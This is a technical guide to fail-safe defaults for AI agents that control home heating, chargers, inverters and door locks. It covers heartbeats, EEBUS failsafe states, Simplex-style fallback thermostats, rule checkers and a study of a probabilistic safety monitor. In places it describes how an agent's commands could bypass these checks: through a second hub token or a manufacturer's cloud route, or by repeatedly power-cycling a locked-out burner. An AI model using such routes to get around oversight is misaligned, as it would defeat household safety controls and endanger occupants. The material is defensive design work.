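A heartbeat is a regular message that shows the sender is still running and reachable. The device restarts a countdown each time a heartbeat arrives and enters its default state if the countdown reaches zero. A time-limited command includes an end time, so "heat to 20 degrees until six" lapses at six even if nobody cancels it. A watchdog timer is a countdown circuit that protects a device if its own software freezes. The main program has to reset the timer every second or so. If the resets stop, the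 circuit restarts the processor or switches off its outputs.

These methods cover different failures. A heartbeat from the agent doesn't help if the thermostat's own program has frozen, and a watchdog in the thermostat doesn't detect that the agent is gone. A time-limited command needs no steady traffic, but the device obeys it until it expires, even if the agent fails a minute after sending it. The device also needs a clock, which must be correct if the command gives an end time. If the command gives a duration instead, the device counts from the command's arrival, so a command that spent an hour in a queue ends an hour late. Including both the sending time and the duration in the command avoids this, as long as the device's clock is correct.

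### A timeout on a car charger

Home Assistant's *Set failsafe* describes a simple version of such a default in Keba car chargers. The owner chooses a timeout of 1 to 3,600 seconds and a fallback current of 6 to 63 amps. If no new current setting arrives within the timeout, the charger switches to the fallback. At 6 amps on an ordinary European single-phase supply, the car would still gain about 14 kilowatt-hours in ten hours, so its owner could probably drive to work in the morning.

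Setting the fallback to 0 stops charging, which is the most cautious choice, but setting the timeout to 0 turns the protection off.

A third setting determines whether the charger keeps these values after a restart. If the owner leaves it at 0, as in Home Assistant's example, even a brief power cut will erase the timeout and the fallback. If the same power cut also disables the hub, nothing will restore them. The owner should therefore set it to 1, which stores the values permanently.

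The charger has no separate heartbeat, so the hub has to repeat the current setting within the timeout, even when it hasn't changed. If a script on the hub repeats the AI agent's last setting every 20 seconds, the charger keeps receiving commands long after the agent has stopped, and the timeout doesn't trigger. The script should repeat the setting only if it has recently received a message from the agent.

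Eight Sleep's Backup Mode has a similar gap, because it starts automatically when the Wi-Fi fails but not when the servers fail. A heartbeat must come from whatever the device depends on, since nearby equipment can keep responding after that system has failed.

### Choosing the timeout

A short timeout causes needless fallbacks, because ordinary networks lose messages. Suppose the agent sends a heartbeat every minute and the network loses one message in 100 at random. A device that falls back after one missed heartbeat would do so about 14 times a day. If it waited for two misses in a row, it would fall back about once a week. If it waited for three, it would fall back about once every two years.

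Real networks often lose messages in bursts, so these figures are too optimistic. A router that takes three minutes to restart will trigger any timeout shorter than that. A designer can get a better estimate by recording the gaps between heartbeats for a few weeks, and can then set the timeout longer than nearly all of them.

Until the timeout expires, the device keeps following the agent's last command, which may have become harmful. The upper limit on the timeout therefore depends on how long the worst state the agent could leave the device in can last before it causes harm (its grace period). If an electric heater at full power would make a small bedroom dangerously hot in 40 minutes, and the room keeps warming for five minutes after the heater switches off, the timeout must be shorter than 35 minutes.

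When the network's normal gaps are longer than the grace period allows, no timeout works. The designer then has to improve the connection, forbid the commands that leave so little time, or add a local limit, such as a thermostat on the heater itself.

The effects of a needless fallback matter too. Nobody is likely to mind if a car charges slowly for two minutes, so a charger can have a short timeout. A heat pump that stops and restarts at every lost message will wear out sooner.

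### The EEBUS power-limit rules

EEBUS, a communication standard for energy devices in buildings, has a much fuller set of rules. Grid operators in Germany can use it to limit how much power a home draws from or feeds into the grid. The EEBus Initiative's *EEBus High-Level Test Specification Limitation of Power Production* (2024) lists the rules for equipment that produces power, such as a solar inverter. A controller, which the standard calls an "energy guard", sends the limit, and the inverter or the home's energy manager follows it. An energy manager can also act as the controller for the devices it manages. An AI agent that manages a home's energy might therefore have to follow the rules for both receiving and sending limits.

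The controller and the inverter each send a heartbeat at least every 60 seconds, and the inverter enters its failsafe state after 120 seconds without receiving one. If one heartbeat is lost, a controller that sends them every 60 seconds has no margin, because the next is due just as the 120 seconds run out. Sending them every 50 seconds leaves 20 seconds to spare.

The rules define five states:

- Init. The inverter starts here after every restart and keeps its output within the failsafe limit, a value stored in advance. A heartbeat followed by an acceptable limit moves it to "limited". If the command instead lifts the limit, or the inverter rejects it, the next state is "unlimited/controlled". After 120 seconds without both a heartbeat and a command, the inverter may go to "unlimited/autonomous".
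- Limited. The inverter obeys the limit it has received. When the controller lifts the limit or its duration runs out, the inverter moves to "unlimited/controlled". After 120 seconds of silence it enters "failsafe".
- Unlimited/controlled. The inverter is in contact with the controller, and no limit applies beyond its normal maximum. It enters "limited" if it accepts a new limit and "failsafe" after 120 seconds of silence.
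- Failsafe. The inverter returns to the failsafe limit and stays there for a minimum time, which the manufacturer presets to between 2 and 24 hours. It leaves early if a heartbeat and a command arrive, with the same results as in "init". It may also go to "unlimited/autonomous" if a heartbeat arrives but no command follows within 120 seconds, or when the minimum time is over.
- Unlimited/autonomous. The inverter runs on its own program with no limit from the controller. A heartbeat and a command bring it back under control.

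The timeline below applies these rules to an imaginary 10-kilowatt inverter with a failsafe limit of 4 kilowatts and a minimum stay of two hours.

| Time | Event | State afterwards | Highest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:58:00 | The inverter restarts | Init | 4 kW |
| 11:58:40 | A heartbeat arrives | Init | 4 kW |
| 11:59:00 | A 6 kW limit arrives, valid for four hours | Limited | 6 kW |
| 12:30:00 | The last heartbeat arrives, then the network fails | Limited | 6 kW |
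| 12:32:00 | 120 seconds have passed in silence | Failsafe | 4 kW |
| 14:32:00 | The minimum stay ends | Unlimited/autonomous | 10 kW |
| 15:10:00 | Heartbeats resume | Unlimited/autonomous | 10 kW |
| 15:10:30 | A new 6 kW limit arrives, valid for two hours | Limited | 6 kW |
| 17:10:30 | The limit runs out | Unlimited/controlled | 10 kW |

The rules make the change at 14:32 optional. Another inverter could stay at 4 kilowatts until the controller returned, so a designer has to check what each product does. Losing contact can also raise the output. If the limit at noon had been 2 kilowatts, the inverter could have doubled its output on entering the failsafe state.

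An inverter that loses contact with its controller while running must stay at its failsafe limit for at least two hours, but one that restarts without contact may drop the limit after two minutes. The shorter time is there because an inverter in a house with no controller would otherwise start every day under a limit that nobody could lift. However, it also means that a brief power cut can let an inverter drop its limit before the two hours are over.

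The rules for rejected commands have a similar weakness. EEBUS expresses production limits as negative numbers, and the inverter must reject a positive one. Read literally, the rules then move the inverter from "failsafe" to "unlimited/controlled", because it has received a heartbeat and a command. A controller with a sign error could therefore remove the failsafe limit by sending a command that the inverter rejects.

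### Limits on consumption

A different set of EEBUS rules covers devices that draw power, such as car chargers and heat pumps. Bender's *EEBUS*, a manual page for a charger, gives a range of 2 to 24 hours (7,200 to 86,400 seconds) for the minimum time in the failsafe state for consumption, the same as for production.

Heartbeats and failsafe limits also apply in both directions, according to VDE FNN's *Requirements for the technical design of the physical and logical interfaces* (2024), a guideline from the German forum for grid technology. The guideline gives no timings, so charger designers should take them from EEBUS's consumption specification and not assume that the 60- and 120-second values are the same there.

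VDE FNN has the controller send the failsafe limits and their duration while the connection is working. The device no longer has to follow the limits once that time is over. A household responsible for the fault must repair it immediately or accept a permanent limit at the minimum power, usually 4.2 kilowatts under German rules.

The guideline also allows older devices that receive their limits through a relay, a switch that can only be on or off. A relay carries no heartbeat to the device and no confirmation back to the sender. It limits a heat pump's power only while it is active, so if the controller loses power or someone cuts the wire, an ordinary relay circuit lets the heat pump use full power. With a digital connection, the same failure would put the heat pump in its failsafe state.

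### Why a heartbeat is not enough

A heartbeat proves only that the program sending it is running and can reach the device. With a language-model agent, that program is usually ordinary software that calls the model when it needs a decision. It can keep sending heartbeats while the model is unavailable, repeating itself, or working from a temperature reading that hasn't changed in a day.

The agent's software can include the times of its last sensor reading and last completed decision in each heartbeat, so that the device can fall back to local control if either is too old. Calling the model for every heartbeat would test it more directly, but one heartbeat a minute would mean 1,440 calls a day. Sending heartbeats only if the model has answered correctly within, say, the past half hour would require fewer calls. An agent that passes these checks could still be making bad decisions.

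If a background routine resets the watchdog timer automatically, the main program can fail without triggering the watchdog. The main program should reset the timer at the end of each control cycle, after it has read its sensors and checked its outputs.

People in the house can also check the heartbeat. KOSTAL's *Smart Grid power limitation* describes an energy meter that displays the time since the last heartbeat and the power limit that will apply if the connection fails. Someone wondering why the car is charging slowly can then find the cause without asking the agent.

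### A simple controller that can take over

Detecting bad decisions requires checking what the agent does. In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller runs the equipment as long as a simple, trusted one could still restore safety. A separate switch hands control to the simple controller when conditions reach a fixed boundary, so nobody has to understand why the complex controller made its choice.

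For example, a household might let an agent control the heating while a basic thermostat protects the pipes. The boundary has to leave the thermostat enough time:

switching temperature = lowest safe temperature + cooling rate × (time between checks + time for the heating to respond) + sensor error

Suppose the lowest safe temperature is 5°C and the coldest room loses 1°C an hour with the heating off. If the thermostat checks every 10 minutes, the radiators take 50 minutes to have an effect, and the sensor may be wrong by 0.5°C, the switching temperature is 6.5°C. The agent can control the heating freely above that temperature, but below it the thermostat turns on the heating regardless of the agent's commands.

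The calculation is only as accurate as the assumed cooling rate. With a window open in a storm, the room might lose 4°C an hour, and the thermostat would have to take over at 9.5°C. The design also needs a simple controller that can make things safe. A thermostat can warm a room, but no comparably simple device can tell whether the person at the door is a carer or a burglar, so a simple lock controller can only apply a fixed default.

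The switch has to be the last component before the boiler's relay. If the agent can reach the relay by another route, such as the boiler manufacturer's cloud service, it can override the thermostat without the agent or the thermostat detecting a fault.

### Rules outside the model

Another check blocks certain commands before they reach a device. *Childproofing the Control Plane* (2026), a blog post about connecting the agent OpenClaw to Home Assistant, proposes writing the rules in Cedar, a language for permissions. The agent's software would submit each command to a rule checker, which would return the same result for the same request whatever the model had been told.

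The rules in the post let the agent adjust lights and heating but forbid it to unlock any door, disable automations or change a lock's default. The author had not yet connected the parts, so the post describes a design but gives no evidence of how well it works.

Another example allows the agent to set the bedroom temperature only when someone is home and the time is between 6 p.m. and midnight. On its own, this rule creates a new hazard, because the agent could turn up the heat and then lose permission to turn it down when midnight passes or everyone leaves. After a permission expires, the agent should always still be able to return the device to its default, or the local controller should do so as soon as the permission ends.

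Rules like these can stop forbidden actions, such as unlocking the door at night, but they don't catch failures to act, such as not locking it in the evening. They also miss harmful uses of a permitted command unless somebody has written limits on its values. Under most of the post's examples, an agent that may set the temperature can set it to 5°C or 35°C.

In the proposed design, the agent's own software calls the checker, so a fault in that software or a second access token for the hub could let commands bypass it. A checker in the hub would cover every command that passes through the hub, and a limit in the device covers commands that reach the device by other routes.

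### Predicting an unsafe state

Some hazards come from a series of steps that are each harmless. If an agent turns on the stove under a pan and then leaves the kitchen when asked to fetch a parcel, the pan may boil dry. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that tries to predict such outcomes early enough to prevent them.

The monitor reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. It then counts how often one combination of these facts followed another in earlier runs. In the stove example, the agent turned the stove on in 31 of 184 recorded steps from the starting state, so the estimated probability is about 17%. The monitor uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes if that chance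 falls below a chosen threshold.

Wang and colleagues tested a monitor on simulated household tasks. It intervened either by stopping the agent or by adding a warning to the agent's prompt and letting it continue.

| Intervention | Unsafe tasks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the chance of staying safe is below 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop if below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
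| Stop if below 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop if below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn if below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented most unsafe behavior but left nearly nine in ten tasks unfinished, so a household would soon turn such a monitor off. The warning kept most of the agent's usefulness, but one task in seven was still unsafe because the agent had to read the warning and act on it. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now well outdated, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current agents. A better model might make fewer mistakes and respond better to warnings.

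Stopping the agent can still leave the house unsafe. If the agent stops after leaving the kitchen, the stove stays on. In a real home, the monitor would have to stop the agent and also trigger the stove's own default, such as switching off.

The researchers also tested the monitor on a driving simulator. It warned of every violation, and at a 30% threshold it gave no false alarms. But in three of the seven scenarios the average warning came less than a second before the violation, and in one of those, 0.01 seconds before. Raising the threshold to 70% gave more than 15 seconds of warning in two of those three, but with a false-alarm rate of 100%. Household hazards often develop more slowly than road accidents, so the method may have more time to work in a kitchen.

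The probabilities are uncertain. Wang and colleagues used 30 recorded runs per task, but calculated that household tasks would need between 530 and 100,000 runs to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error of no more than ten percentage points. Even that guarantee assumes that the chosen facts capture everything relevant. If they leave out whether a child is in the kitchen, the monitor will treat a kitchen with a toddler in it the same as an empty one. The monitor also cannot learn from new behavior during use, so replacing the agent's model would require new recordings.

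### When the monitor and the agent share a part

All these checks lose much of their value if they depend on the same equipment as the agent. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous heating decision once a year and the monitor misses one in 100 of them. The two together would fail about once a century. But if both read the same temperature sensor, and it gets stuck once in ten years, they will fail together once in ten years, even with a better monitor.

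For this reason, the pipe thermostat in the earlier example needs its own sensor, preferably of a different type and in a different place. Two identical sensors on the same wall can both read too high when the sun shines on them. Disagreement between the sensors is a reason to use a default that is safe for either reading, because the agent and the monitor may be unable to determine which is right. An ordinary thermal cut-out, which switches a heater off when the metal inside it gets too hot, is useful partly because it shares no software, network or data with the agent.

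If the monitor and the hub use the same power strip, one tripped switch disables both, so a monitor that has to send a "stop" command can't send it. A safer design is for the monitor to hold a relay closed while everything is normal, so that the heater switches off if the monitor loses power. A device whose default state needs power, such as a motorised valve, needs a battery that the hub does not use.

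Software can be a shared part too. If a maker updates the thermostat and its monitor on the same night, one bug could disable both, much as the 2016 Nest update disabled the local controller. Installing the updates a few weeks apart would reduce this risk, but the device updated second would wait longer for any security fix.

### Returning control to the agent

When the connection returns, the agent's plans may be hours out of date. Suppose the noon outage ends at eleven at night, and the four o'clock command to heat the house is still queued. Delivering it then would warm the house just as everyone goes to bed.

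VDE FNN avoids such a queue by requiring the controller to reject commands during a communication fault and log that they did not take effect. EEBUS adds a check on the device: in the "init", "failsafe" and "unlimited/autonomous" states, an inverter considers a limit only if it arrives within 60 seconds of a heartbeat, and considers other settings only after that. This rule checks the order of the messages but not their age, so an old heartbeat and an old command could still satisfy it if the network stored them and delivered both later.

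Each command should therefore carry the time it was sent, an expiry time and a sequence number, so the device can reject commands that are too old or have been replaced by a later one. The device has to check these values just before it acts, since a delay between checking and acting set off the AWS outage.

Before sending new commands, the agent should read the actual state of the house. The thermostat may have followed its own schedule, someone may have turned the dial, or a command sent before the outage may or may not have taken effect. The agent needs to know which of these happened, because a change made by a person should normally stand. It should also send absolute settings such as "20 degrees", not relative ones such as "two degrees warmer", which depend on a starting point that may have changed.

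Reading what happened during an outage takes time, but EEBUS requires the controller to send a heartbeat and a limit within 60 seconds of finding that communication is possible again. That deadline is reasonable for a power limit, which means the same thing whatever happened during the outage. An agent that controls heating or locks can take longer, because the default is already keeping the house in an acceptable state.

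An EEBUS device on an unreliable connection could enter and leave its failsafe state 15 times an hour if the network repeatedly works for one minute and then fails for three. The two-hour minimum stay does not prevent this, because a heartbeat and a command end it early. A device can instead stay in its failsafe state until heartbeats have arrived without a gap for, say, five minutes. It would then remain there throughout the unstable period, and the agent would regain control just five minutes after the network recovers.

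Energy equipment already uses delays and margins of this kind. gridX, which makes home energy-management software, has an eight-minute lock before a car can resume charging. homebattery's *Device class locks* describes a controller that blocks a home battery when a cell gets too hot and releases it only when every cell has cooled to a set margin below that temperature. The controller's check for missing consumption data has no such margin and clears when data arrive, so a poor connection could still make charging start and stop.

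Control should return to the agent more slowly after a fault than after a lost connection. If a monitor took over because the agent had let the house get too cold, a warm house shows only that the thermostat worked, and the agent may make the same decision again an hour later. A designer can allow one automatic return, in case the cause was temporary, but keep the local controller in charge after a second takeover on the same day until a person has looked at the log.

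## Defaults for heating and cooling

A thermostat that has lost contact with its agent can switch off, hold its last setting, go to a fixed moderate temperature or follow its stored schedule. The right choice depends mainly on who is at home and how quickly the house changes temperature. A night at 12°C can make a frail person seriously ill, even though it does the house no damage.

### How fast a house cools

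When the heating stops, a simple formula estimates the indoor temperature:

T(t) = T_out + (T_0 − T_out) · e^(−t/τ)

T(t) is the indoor temperature after t hours, T_0 is the indoor temperature when the heating stops, and T_out is the outdoor temperature, assumed to be constant. The number e is about 2.718. The time constant τ (tau) is the number of hours it takes for the gap between indoor and outdoor temperatures to shrink to about 37% of its original size, so a house with a longer τ loses heat more slowly. Insulation and heavy walls make τ longer, and drafts make it shorter.

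The table shows how long two houses take to cool from 20°C when it is −10°C outside.

| Indoor temperature | Slow house (τ = 50 hours) | Leaky house (τ = 15 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 18°C | 3.5 hours | 1 hour |
| 16°C | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| 4°C | 38 hours | 11 hours |
| 0°C | 55 hours | 16 hours |

Both values of τ seem realistic, based on a model of homes in Duluth, Minnesota, in *Surviving the Next Polar Vortex* by RMI, a US energy research group. Without power, a typical 1950s home took 8 hours to fall below 40°F (4.4°C), a 1980s home took 23 hours, and one built to the very demanding Passive House standard took 152 hours. The outdoor temperature ranged from −15 to −32°C (Gartman, 2022, slides). If the homes started at 20°C and the outdoor temperature stayed at the midpoint of that range, τ would be about 18 hours for the 1950s home and 51 hours for the 1980s one.

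Owners can estimate τ for their house by turning the heating off for a night. If the house cools from 20 to 17°C in six hours while it is 2°C outside, τ is about 33 hours. A night with steady weather gives the best estimate. *Quantifying national space heating flexibility potential at high spatial resolution* (2024), which estimated τ from temperature records of 742 British homes, used only periods when the outdoor temperature varied by less than 2°C. Owners should measure again in summer, because a study of 10,000 homes cited in *Unmasking the Role of Remote Sensors in Comfort, Energy and Demand Response* (2024) found notable differences between seasons.

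The formula leaves out sunshine, body heat and appliances, which slow the cooling, and wind and open doors, which speed it up. It also uses one temperature for the whole house, so it can't predict when pipes will freeze. Suppose a pipe runs through an outer wall at a point where the temperature is halfway between indoors and outdoors. When it is −10°C outside, the pipe reaches 0°C while the room is still at 10°C, after about 20 hours in the slow house and 6 in the leaky one.

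### Indoor temperatures that harm people

WHO (2018) gives 18°C as a safe indoor temperature for the general population in cold seasons, but says older people, children and the chronically ill may need warmer homes. Most of the harm from cold occurs without hypothermia. Cold can trigger heart attacks, strokes and breathing problems, according to the UK Health Security Agency's *How does cold weather affect health?* (2026).

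18°C is a widely accepted minimum, but WHO acknowledges that nobody has established exactly where the harm begins. In one of the Scottish studies it reviewed, residents of homes below 16°C had nearly five times the odds of high blood pressure. Cold homes are often damp and their residents are often poor, so temperature may not explain the whole difference. But two randomized trials in Japan also found higher blood pressure in colder homes.

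Cambridge University Hospitals' *How to stay warm* advises heating a baby's room to between 16 and 20°C to reduce the risk of sudden infant death. It recommends at least 18°C for people who are over 65, ill or not very mobile. A house with one thermostat can meet both recommendations by staying between 18 and 20°C. Healthy, active people under 65 can safely choose a cooler home.

The limits for heat are less certain. Health Canada's *Guidance on upper indoor temperature limits* (2026) recommends no more than 26°C for people aged 60 and over, and warns that harm rises sharply above 31°C. Its evidence includes a laboratory study of only 16 healthy, active people, and it cautions that 26°C may still be too hot for someone who is very frail. WHO (2018) sets no firm upper limit for indoor temperature because it found no studies that directly measured the effect of indoor heat on deaths. Even without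 such studies, the danger is clear from British Columbia's 2021 heatwave, in which at least 619 people died, 98% of them indoors.

The cooling formula also works for a house that is warming up. If the air conditioning stops at 24°C while it is 36°C outside, the slow house passes 26°C after about 9 hours and 31°C after about 44. The leaky house passes 26°C after about 3 hours and 31°C after about 13. Cooler nights would delay this and sunny windows would speed it up. Opening the windows at night may help, but if they stay closed, the house can stay hot long after the air outside has cooled, and get hotter each day. A fan is not a reliable backup. The US public health agency, CDC, warns in *What to Do to Protect Yourself During a Power Outage* that fans do not prevent heat illness when it is very hot.

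### Google's safety temperatures

Some thermostats have a built-in minimum temperature that applies whatever the agent or user has chosen. Google's Nest thermostats start the heating when the house drops to a "safety temperature", even if they are set to "Off" or to an energy-saving or away setting. The default is 4°C (40°F), according to Google's *Nest thermostat Safety Temperatures*. The feature works without Wi-Fi, so it would still protect an empty house in the noon outage, although the owner would not receive the usual alert.

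The equivalent limit for cooling is off by default in homes with central air conditioning, according to Google's *Thermostat safety temperatures*. If an agent turned the cooling off and then lost contact during a heatwave, the thermostat would not turn it back on as the house got hotter. This default saves energy in an empty house, but a household with a frail member should turn the limit on and set it to 26°C or lower.

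Google describes the 4°C heating minimum as protection for the building, and it is 14 degrees below WHO's figure of 18°C for people. In the slow house, an occupant would spend more than 34 hours below 18°C before the heating started. Someone in the house could turn the heating up sooner, but an override is weak protection for the people who need it most. Infants can't operate a thermostat, and Public Health England's *Minimum home temperature* notes that those most vulnerable to cold may not feel it because of changes that come with age.

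A minimum of 4°C may not protect even the pipes. With the room at 4°C, the pipe in the outer wall would freeze whenever the outdoor temperature fell below −4°C. Insulating the pipe on its cold side would allow a lower minimum.

If the owner has connected a separate Nest temperature sensor, the thermostat applies the safety temperature to the reading from whichever sensor is active. A sensor in a bedroom with its own electric heater could read 18°C while the kitchen pipes freeze. The safety temperature also depends on a working thermostat, so the dead batteries in the 2016 Nest failure would have disabled it.

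### Comparing the four defaults

The table compares the four defaults in the slow and leaky houses. The fixed setting heats to 18°C and cools to 26°C.

| Default | Winter, house empty | Winter, healthy adults at home | Winter, infant or frail person at home | Heatwave, people at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Pipes may freeze in 6 to 20 hours | Uncomfortable by evening | Below 18°C in 1 to 4 hours | Above 26°C in 3 to 9 hours |
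| Hold last state | Depends on the last command | Depends on the last command | Depends on the last command | Depends on the last command |
| Fixed setting | Safe but wasteful | Safe, slightly cool | Safe for most | Safe for most |
| Stored schedule | Safe if its lowest setting protects the pipes | Usually comfortable | Night setting may be too cold | Safe only if it includes cooling |

Switching off the heating and cooling is an acceptable default for an empty house in summer, unless there are pets or medicines inside. Holding the last state is a poor default when an agent is in control, because an outage can prolong a change the agent meant to be temporary, such as stopping the heating for half an hour while electricity is expensive.

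The stored schedule suits healthy adults, since it reflects their own habits. It works less well when the household has changed. A schedule that lets the house cool to 14°C at night may have suited a couple in their thirties, but that temperature is too cold for their newborn or a visiting grandparent. The local controller can follow the schedule without letting the temperature fall below 18°C while a vulnerable person is staying there.

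A fixed setting is safer than a schedule that nobody has kept up to date. It must specify whether to heat or cool as well as the temperature, because a thermostat in heating mode won't cool a room that reaches 35°C. When it is −10°C outside, keeping an empty house at 18°C takes 40% more heat than keeping it at 10°C, because heat loss is proportional to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. That is a modest expense for a day or two, and it avoids leaving a frail person at 10°C if the controller wrongly assumes that the house is empty. The default should therefore treat the house as occupied unless someone has confirmed that it isn't.

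### Why a burner shuts off

A thermostat should keep calling for heat after it loses its agent, but the burner should stop when it develops a fault. A house takes hours to become dangerously cold, whereas a gas valve left open without a flame can create an explosion risk within seconds.

*EN 298:2022*, the European standard for automatic gas and oil burner controls, describes a fuel valve that opens only while it receives power. If the flame detector shows that the burner has gone out, the control cuts power to the valve. The thermostat supplies only a start signal, so an agent that raises the target temperature is only requesting heat. The burner control then runs its own sequence, which may include blowing out leftover gas before ignition, and closes the valve if no flame appears in time.

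The control must also handle its own faults. If a component fails, the control must do one of the following:

- stop working with the fuel valves closed
- shut the burner down within three seconds, or lock it out
- keep operating while still meeting the standard's other functional requirements
- detect the fault at the next start-up and then shut down, which the standard allows only for controls that run for less than 24 hours at a time.

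A lock-out keeps the burner off until it is reset. Under the standard, only a manual reset can clear a non-volatile lock-out, while a volatile one also clears when the mains power goes off and comes back. Switching a thermostat can clear some volatile lock-outs too. An agent could therefore keep restarting a faulty burner without sending a reset command, either by repeatedly turning the heating off and on or by controlling a smart plug that powers the boiler. The hub should give the agent no access to the boiler's power supply or reset function, and should limit how often the agent can call for heat.

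A thermal cut-out, separate from the thermostat, protects against overheating. CENELEC's *EN IEC 60730-2-9:2019/A1:2019* (2019), a European standard for temperature controls, distinguishes a thermostat, which regulates normal operation and may have a user setting, from a thermal cut-out, which acts only when something has gone wrong and has no user setting. Some cut-outs reset themselves after cooling, and others must be reset by a person. Manufacturers typically rate the self-resetting type for between 300 and 10,000 operations. If an agent kept running a heater with blocked vents and the cut-out tripped four times an hour, a cut-out rated for 300 operations would reach its limit in about three days. The local controller should treat repeated trips as a fault and stop calling for heat.

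The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/426* (2016) requires that controlling devices in gas appliances never overrule safety devices, so an agent cannot be given priority over them. It also requires that neither a power failure nor the return of power creates danger. International standards now explicitly cover remote control. IEC's current temperature-control standard (2026) includes equipment that people operate by smartphone, and its burner-control standard (2026) covers controls that respond to wired or wireless signals.

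A burner that shuts down safely still leaves the house without heat, and a minimum temperature set in the thermostat can't restore it. If the thermostat has called for heat for an hour and the room is still cooling, it should sound an alarm in the house and alert someone elsewhere. A frail person's room in the leaky house might already be below 18°C by then, so that household needs a second source of heat. A fixed electric heater with its own thermostat and cut-out is a good choice, though it won't work in a power cut. Improvised heating can be dangerous, and *Keeping warm and well*, the British government's cold-weather advice, warns that unsuitable appliances increase the risk of carbon monoxide poisoning.

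### A layered default

A safe design has three layers. The first is the burner's flame detection and thermal cut-outs, which neither the agent nor the thermostat can change. The second is the local controller, which keeps the house within a temperature band. The third is the agent, which can choose any temperature inside that band.

The band depends on who is at home. These values are reasonable starting points:

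| Household | Start heating below | Stop heating above | Start cooling above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed empty | 10°C, or whatever protects the coldest pipe | 18°C | No limit, unless there are pets or medicines |
| Adults, including older or ill people | 18°C | 24°C | 26°C |
| Infant | 18°C | 20°C | 26°C |

The 26°C limit for an infant comes from guidance for older adults, so any medical advice the parents have should override it. Someone very frail may need warmer rooms in winter and cooler ones in summer. Healthy adults can lower their own minimum if they prefer a cooler house.

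The agent may narrow the temperature band but should not be able to widen it. For example, it can raise the minimum to 20°C when a grandparent arrives, but only a person should be able to declare the house empty, which widens the band until a set return time. Every command from the agent should expire, after which the controller follows the stored schedule within the band, or uses the fixed setting if the schedule is missing or out of date.

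With this design, the noon outage has little effect. The family confirms that the house is empty until four, so the controller accepts the agent's 15°C setting. At four the setting expires, and the stored schedule heats the house even though the internet is still down. If a grandparent had stayed home, nobody would have declared the house empty, and the controller would have kept it at 18°C from the start.

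## Defaults for locks and doors

A thermostat can stay at a temperature that suits both the family and the pipes, but a front door is either locked or unlocked. Locking it could trap someone in a fire, while leaving it unlocked lets a burglar walk in. A door that is locked from the outside but still opens with the inside handle avoids much of this conflict.

### What locks do when something fails

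A magnetic lock has an electromagnet on the door frame and a steel plate on the door. The magnet holds the plate only while current flows, so the door unlocks when the power fails. iDigHardware (2012), a website about door hardware and building codes, explains that all magnetic locks are fail-safe in this way.

An electric strike replaces the metal plate in the door frame that receives the latch. A moving part in the strike either holds the latch or releases it. A fail-safe strike needs power to hold the latch, and a fail-secure strike needs power to release it.

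According to Komando's *The power went out. Does your smart garage door open?* (2026), most smart locks run on AA batteries. In a typical model, a small motor slides the deadbolt, which then stays in place without power.

| Lock | Mains power fails | Battery runs out | Network fails or agent stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic lock | Unlocks, unless it has a backup battery | Unlocks if the mains is off too | Stays as it is |
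| Fail-safe strike | Unlocks from outside, unless it has a backup battery | Unlocks from outside if the mains is off too | Stays as it is |
| Fail-secure strike | Stays locked from outside, but a key usually works | Same as in a power cut, if the mains is off too | Stays as it is |
| Battery deadbolt | No change | Bolt stays where it last stopped | Bolt stays where it is, and the keypad still works |

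If a lock's default is to stay as it is, an agent that releases the strike for a delivery and then loses contact could leave the door unlocked all night. The local controller should time each release itself and end it after a few seconds. If a faulty agent is still connected, any of these locks will carry out a wrong command unless a rule outside the model blocks it.

### Separating exit from entry

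iDigHardware (2022) explains that, contrary to common belief, not every exit door must be fail-safe, because the inside handle of an ordinary electric lock is mechanical and works without power. People can therefore still leave through a fail-secure front door during a power cut, while it stays locked from the outside. A fail-safe door would unlock and let anyone in, including someone who had cut the power on purpose.

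The best default for most front doors is to stay locked from the outside but open from the inside with a handle that physically moves the latch and bolt. A magnetic lock has no such connection to a handle, so a home with one needs a button near the door that cuts the lock's power directly, without relying on other electronics, though a mechanical handle is simpler. ICC's *2021 IBC Code and Commentary*, a US model building code with official explanations, requires this kind of button for certain electrically locked exits in larger buildings, and requires the lock to stay open for at least 30 seconds after someone presses it.

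A door with a handle on the inside can still trap people. In Android Authority's *I have a new smart home fear* (2026), a journalist describes being locked in a rented home because the smart lock's motor could no longer grip the deadbolt and the inside catch would not move it either. The owner took more than 24 hours to resolve the problem. The guests were on the ground floor and found another way out, which might have been impossible in a high-rise apartment.

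Software can block an exit too. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) notice *dormakaba Recalls Delayed Egress Locks Due to Risk of Entrapment* (2021) covers about 2,400 locks that are meant to release 15 or 30 seconds after someone pushes the door, but could fail to open. It lists 56 incidents and no injuries, and the remedy is a repair to the locks' built-in software. Purely mechanical exits also fail. CPSC's *Door Locksets Recalled Due to Risk of Entrapment in an Emergency* (2016) covers about 70,000 locksets whose latches could break and leave the door locked from the inside. An owner should therefore test the inside handle from time to time, with the bolt extended and the batteries removed.

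### What codes require of homes

The International Residential Code, a model that US states and cities adopt with their own changes, requires each dwelling to have at least one exit door. Under the 2009 edition, quoted in iDigHardware (2010), exit doors must open from inside "without the use of a key or special knowledge or effort". This rules out a deadbolt that needs a key on the inside, at least on the required exit. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the rule covers a house's other doors, so an owner should ask the local building department. The US housing department's inspection rules (HUD, 2020) are clearer and prohibit such deadbolts on any door that serves as an exit.

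ICC gives a combination lock and a hidden release as examples of special knowledge. An exit that opens only through an app, a code or a spoken request to an agent would presumably also break the rule against requiring special knowledge. The residential code applies a similar rule to escape windows because, as Fine Homebuilding's *Emergency Escape and Rescue Openings* (2019) explains, people who are panicked, half-asleep and breathing smoke don't operate a window normally.

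A public exit door must normally unlatch with a single motion, but an apartment door may have a separate deadbolt if the deadbolt can be opened from inside without a key or tool. This exception does not apply to assisted-living facilities and group homes, according to iDigHardware.

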